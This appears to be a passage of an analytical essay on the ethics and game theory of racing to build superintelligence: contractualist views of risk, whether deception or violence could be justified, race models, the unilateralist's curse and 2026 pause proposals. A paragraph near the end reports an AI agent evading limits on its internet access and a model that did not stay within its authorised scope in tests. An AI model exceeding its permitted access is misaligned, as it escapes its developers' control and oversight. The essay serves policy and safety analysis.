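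Regulators sometimes reason similarly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that industry should not normally expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. A launch with a 10 percent risk would exceed that limit a thousandfold. The limit is also a reply to Decker, because it uses a number to protect each person without adding up everyone's gains and losses.

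The question is harder when the people at risk might also live much longer. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. A child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who limps. But before anyone knows who will die, the riskier vaccine offers every child better prospects, and Frick argues that people should judge the choice by those prospects.

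Judged this way, contractualism can favour haste. In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch gives everyone about 1,400 more years. If waiting ten years lowered the risk from 10 to 5 percent, the 20-year-old would gain about 70 years of life expectancy. A patient with one year to live would lose about 1,260 years, because launching now offers a 90 percent chance of 1,400. The patient's objection to waiting is then the strongest that any individual has. A contractualist can reply that the patient would die of a disease, while a failed launch would kill people who never agreed to take part. That is a reason to give the patient's objection less weight, but hardly to ignore it.

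Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a compromise that adds up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Enough people facing paralysis could outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing headaches could. For superintelligence, this removes convenience and most extra wealth from the possible gain B in the decision rule, but keeps the lives that new medicine would save, which can still add up. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million deaths. If only lives saved count, the delay would have to lower the risk to 8 billion people by about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. Limiting aggregation in this way therefore rules out risking everyone's lives for profit or convenience, but leaves open whether to risk them for life-saving medicine.

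Scanlon's contractualism also gives no weight to the lives that extinction would prevent, as Torres notes, because people who never exist cannot object to anything. A 1 percent risk that everyone dies together is then no worse than a separate 1 percent risk of death for each person, although only the first could end humanity. Many people will think this leaves out something important. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe one another, however, so it leaves room for other reasons to prevent extinction. Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable in itself and that people should therefore want it to continue. This makes extinction worse than the deaths it involves, without implying that people should create as many happy lives as possible.

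### Could the stakes justify deception or violence?

If a launch would be so terrible, someone might conclude that almost anything is permissible to prevent it. Torres fears that people who take the vast numbers in longtermist arguments seriously could come to accept torture, mass surveillance and even nuclear first strikes. One of the examples Torres relies on comes from Häggström's 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. The US president learns that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. With 10¹⁶ lives to come, the expected loss is

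10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10 billion lives,

so a president who maximised expected lives might bomb the whole country, killing more than 80 million people.

Avital Balwit, a researcher at the institute that Bostrom then directed, answered that philosophers who explore a theory's implications are not giving policy advice. Torres replied that research on existential risk aims to change policy, and that its ideas have reached very powerful people. If only people alive today count, the expected loss in Häggström's example is 8,000 lives, and the attack is plainly absurd. The worry about superintelligence remains even then, because a launch with a 10 percent risk of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today.

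Consequentialists usually reply that people who think they have found a justified crime are nearly always mistaken. By itself, this isn't enough when the stakes are so high. If a crime would kill 1,000 people and might prevent 800 million deaths, it has a positive expected value even if the chance of success is only one in 100,000. The reply is much stronger if the crime could also make the catastrophe more likely. Suppose a researcher considers forging test results to frighten a government into a pause. There is a 10 percent chance that the forgery works and lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. There is a 30 percent chance that someone exposes it, which discredits genuine warnings and raises the probability by one point. On average, the forgery changes the probability by

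0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.2 percentage points.

Deception is a mistake whether 8 billion lives or 10¹⁶ are at stake, because it destroys the trust between companies and governments that any agreement to hold back would depend on. Violence could also backfire, by driving AI research into secrecy and turning the public against the people who warned of the danger.

But if the two chances in the example were swapped, the forgery would save 16 million expected lives among people alive today, and a consequentialist who trusted the estimates would have to approve of it. One response is to follow rules that would have good results if everyone accepted them, since many other people will be just as sure of their own estimates and just as wrong. A firm rule against fraud and violence does better than one that lets each person decide when the stakes are high enough to break it. However, Brad Hooker, who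 defends this kind of theory in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), includes a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules to do so, and extinction would clearly be a disaster. Anyone who defends the firm rule must therefore show that private crimes are a bad way to prevent extinction, which depends on the evidence about errors and trust.

Pluralists hold that outcomes are not all that matters. Many of them accept what Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called side constraints, which are limits on what people may do to others, even for the sake of a better result. Nozick left open whether preventing a moral catastrophe could override a constraint. If it never can, nobody may lie even to save humanity, which few people would accept. If a constraint is overridden once a million expected lives are at stake, very small risks to humanity will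 override it. A 1 in 8,000 risk of everyone dying would be enough if only the living count, and a 1 in 10 billion risk would be enough if 10¹⁶ future lives count.

A more defensible exception would also require that the act be almost certain to prevent the catastrophe and that no milder means would work. Private fraud or violence against AI developers would fail both tests, because other people could resume the work and there are lawful ways to restrain it. A government that enforces a ban also uses coercion, as Aaronson points out in comparing restrictions on technology with the War on Drugs. But voters can change a law, courts can review it, and it can apply to every company equally.

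Developers could also use any looser exception. A developer who believed that superintelligence would end most deaths from disease could claim the right to mislead regulators about its dangers, and so could one who feared that a less careful rival might launch first.

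## If rivals will build it anyway, does weighing outcomes still favour restraint?

A laboratory can agree that extinction would be an enormous loss and still launch its system because it fears a careless rival. The decision rule compares launching with holding back and assigns holding back a value of zero, which is right only if nobody else launches. If a rival would launch an equally dangerous system on the same day, holding back would leave everyone facing the same risk.

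The case for restraint weakens as the rival's launch becomes more likely. Suppose any launch carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and the rival is 70 percent likely to launch if the laboratory holds back. Holding back then lowers the risk from 20 to 14 percent, which saves an expected 480 million of the people alive today. Even if the rival is 99 percent likely to launch, holding back saves an expected 16 million, before subtracting the deaths that a successful launch would have prevented.

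### What is best for one and what is best for all

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and riskier, because each firm puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

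A small example shows how that can be rational. A catastrophe costs every firm 100, whoever causes it, and the winner of a safe race gains 50. If one firm stays out, the others still run a 40 percent risk, so it expects −40. If it joins, the risk rises to 42 percent, but it has one chance in five of winning a race that ends safely:

−0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 0.2 × 50 = −36.2.

Joining the race is better for the firm, although every firm would get 0 if nobody raced. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. This incentive can also explain why some executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A common rule would let each firm slow down without falling behind its rivals.

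*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of catastrophe won't deter everyone, however terrible it is, because a loss that strikes all racers equally cancels out when each compares launching with letting a rival launch. The loss cancels exactly only if a firm's choice leaves the total risk unchanged. In the example, joining adds 2 percentage points to the risk, so a firm would stay out if it stood to lose more than 290 in the catastrophe.

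Laboratories that care only about humanity can make the same mistake. Suppose each laboratory in a race adds 3 percentage points to the risk of whichever launch comes first, because everyone tests in more of a hurry. The risk is 8 percent with one laboratory, 17 percent with four and 20 percent with five. Each of the five believes that its own system would be 10 points safer than its rivals'. It takes the 17 percent as given and calculates that joining would lower the risk to

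4/5 × 17 + 1/5 × 7 = 15 percent.

All five therefore join, each believing that it has lowered the risk by 2 points. If none is safer than the others, the risk is 20 percent. Even a laboratory that actually was 10 points safer would raise the risk from 17 to 18 percent by joining, because it would make the other four hurry. It would have to be more than 15 points safer than the others to lower the risk.

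Being the safest developer also addresses only some of the dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, would not stop people from misusing an obedient system. A laboratory that races to solve alignment may therefore increase other risks that solving it would not remove.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

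When nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n).

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps less.

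Armstrong and colleagues' surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
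| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead. Ignorance is always safest in the model. The last row differs from the rest of the pattern because, when skill and enmity are both low, the race is safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

The case with full information also shows why a lead matters. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the second. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The second team has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ / e, so the leader can be that safe without being overtaken. A policy that widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4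 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.5.

If enmity were zero, every team would take full precautions. Perfectly impartial consequentialists who agreed about the facts would not need to race, since they wouldn't care who won. But a laboratory that thinks a rival's success would make the future half as good has an enmity of one half, even if it doesn't care about its own profits. Good intentions therefore don't prevent a race if each laboratory distrusts what the others would do with superintelligence.

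### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and cannot react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. They can race or "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does.

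Let g be the speed of safety as a share of top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety, then

- below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing;
- above (1 − g) × α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium but pacing is;
- between the two limits, either can sustain itself.

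Two firms that advance together gain only α − β, but a firm that advances alone gains α, so one firm may want to keep racing when both would be better off pacing. Suppose α is 40 percent, β is 30 percent and g is one half. The limits are then 5 and 20 percent a year. At a hazard of 10 percent, each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race otherwise. These limits are high because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards.

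Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead if rivals see its progress only when it deploys a model. With the same figures and a discount rate of 12 percent, pacing can be sustained if the delay between development and deployment is no more than about four and a half years at a 10 percent hazard, or about 11 months at a 6 percent hazard.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that knowing about rivals usually adds danger. But in their model each team moves only once, so it can use the knowledge only to adjust its own safety. In a long race, a team can also punish a rival that speeds up, and that threat discourages cheating. Publishing every laboratory's progress could therefore make the race worse if there is no agreement about speed, but it would make an existing agreement easier to keep.

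*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another paper by Gan, estimates how much coordination could help under assumed conditions. In one scenario, a common rule for all laboratories lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent under racing to 5.8 percent. In another, it lowers the risk from 25 percent to 3.8 percent. In the first scenario, a racing laboratory will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by 8.3 percent, 33 times the reduction the common rule would require.

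Governments face similar incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines how states' incentives depend on the gap in their capabilities and the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is high enough, pausing is in each state's own interest, but when states are nearly equal in capability, a race can be the only stable outcome. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race tended to match their rival's last choice between safe and unsafe development. That fits the idea that expectations about rivals sustain a race, though a game is weak evidence about companies or states.

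### The unilateralist's curse

A reckless launch can happen even without rivalry. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when each of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would be good. The most optimistic one goes ahead, so harmful actions are more likely than if a single actor were deciding. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

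If ten actors can each launch a dangerous system, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one launches is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

With two actors, the chance is just under 10 percent. These figures assume the errors are independent. If all ten actors relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would be 5 percent however many there were. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since they share many methods but have different staff and systems.

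The remedy is for each actor to defer to the group. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone launched, independent errors would lead to a wrongful launch only about once in 360,000 cases. But under a stricter rule that let any one actor veto a launch, the group would block a safe launch 40 percent of the time if each actor had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous. That mistake would harm the people who died of disease during the delay.

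Deference can also suppress the best evidence. One laboratory may have run a test that the others have not, and its result would be lost in a majority vote. If laboratories report what they think the majority believes, ten opinions contain little more information than one. They should therefore share their evidence and honest judgments first, and defer only when deciding how to act. Even then, a laboratory that has found a danger should not launch just because the other nine are confident. The curse applies to actions that one actor can impose on everyone, and holding back doesn't force a launch on anybody. It does apply to sabotaging a rival's data centre to impose a pause.

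### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. Suppose a careful laboratory's launch carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a rival's carries 30 percent, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of launching first. The overall risk is 12 percent. Now suppose a pause would lower the careful laboratory's risk to 8 percent. If its lead is long and the rival's chance of launching first rises only to 15 percent, the overall risk falls to 11.3 percent. If its lead is short and the rival's chance rises to 50 percent, the overall risk increases to 19 percent. But if every laboratory adopts this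 condition, nobody pauses in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. The signatories wanted the means to make and check an agreement, which no laboratory could supply alone.

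The AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan the same month. Axios' *First look* describes its proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would disclose everything about their systems except the model weights, the numbers that training produces. The plan would also spread power among more companies and countries. In the race models, adding competitors usually raises the risk, so this part of the plan depends on an agreement that controls their speed.

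Gan lists four ways the project would limit how fast a laboratory advances. The laboratory could stop improving its models and use all its computing power for customers. It could reserve at least 70 percent of that power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could do its AI research with models that are nine months old. Or outside assessors could hold each company to a maximum risk, such as 1 percent a month, which would still add up to 11 percent over a year.

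OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for an agreement. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access, it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A leading laboratory can evidently stop for weeks when it has lost control of its own systems, but these pauses don't show whether it would stop for years to protect people from a danger that no test had yet revealed.

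Also in September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each laboratory, then coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with the rest of the world. He also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it could not overtake them during a slowdown. Those restrictions could widen the lead over China, but they could also deepen the hostility that makes a lead less useful.

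In Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay, President Trump rejects a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping calls the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices affect the odds. He is right, and this is also why "someone will build it anyway" is an incomplete excuse. Even if someone will, the danger of that launch still depends on how hard the other developers have raced.

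### Does one laboratory's restraint achieve anything?

The leading country can gain some time by stopping. The AI Futures Project estimates that it is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if it halted. If the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent and safety research during that year removed a tenth of it, the pause would lower the risk by one percentage point, provided the rival also benefited from the research. Most of that reduction could be lost if the leader kept its findings secret.

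In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laboratory in second place can reduce the risk by slowing down, because a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions. With an enmity of 1, if the second team fell back until the gap grew from 0.3 to 0.5, the leader's chance of success would rise from 30 to 50 percent. This assumes that the leader uses its extra lead for safety, which it might not do if it were in a hurry for other reasons.

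The evidence that one company's restraint leads others to follow is mixed. After Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei also says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. Outside evaluators barely slow a company down, so OpenAI's response shows that rivals will copy a precaution of that kind but is poor evidence that they would copy one that slowed them much more.

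The best argument for slowing down first is that restraint can make agreement possible. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing is worth 0.3448 to the leader. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, or 1.5 percent less. If the rival paces instead, the model's formulas give the leader 0.3699. Slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to reciprocate. The exact figure depends on the example, but the comparison shows how a profit-seeking firm could rationally slow down first even if it expected its rival to keep racing.

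Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can slow rivals and leave everyone better off. A laboratory that promises to pause only while it is ahead gives a close rival no such assurance. It could instead promise to pause whenever its rivals do and let outside evaluators check that it complies. It loses little by making this promise if nobody reciprocates, and the promise, unlike the first, still works when two laboratories are level.

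### How a pause can backfire

A pause could hand the lead to less careful developers, as Bostrom warned. It can also fail even if everyone joins it, because developers may use the time badly. In the first of the AI Futures Project's four options, developers devote all computing power to customers and none to safety research. Existing systems remain dangerous while people use them, so such a pause could add risk without reducing later danger, unless researchers elsewhere made progress.

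A pause can also move development out of public view. Elon Musk told Amodei in reply that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. If they did only that, outsiders would see little change while the systems inside the laboratories grew stronger, and each company would have more reason to suspect the others of cheating. A rule that limits releases therefore also needs a way to inspect training.

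Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a laboratory in Gan's scenario that resumed its usual work after a year could do capability research twice as fast. If sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous than gradual progress, some of the safety gained during the pause would be lost when it ended. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting the computing power used for capability research after the pause.

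Enforcement carries its own danger. Fudenberg and Koh note proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. The threat might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, preventing 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. If enforcing it adds a 5 percent chance of a war that kills half of humanity, that adds 200 million expected deaths, and the pause does more harm than good.
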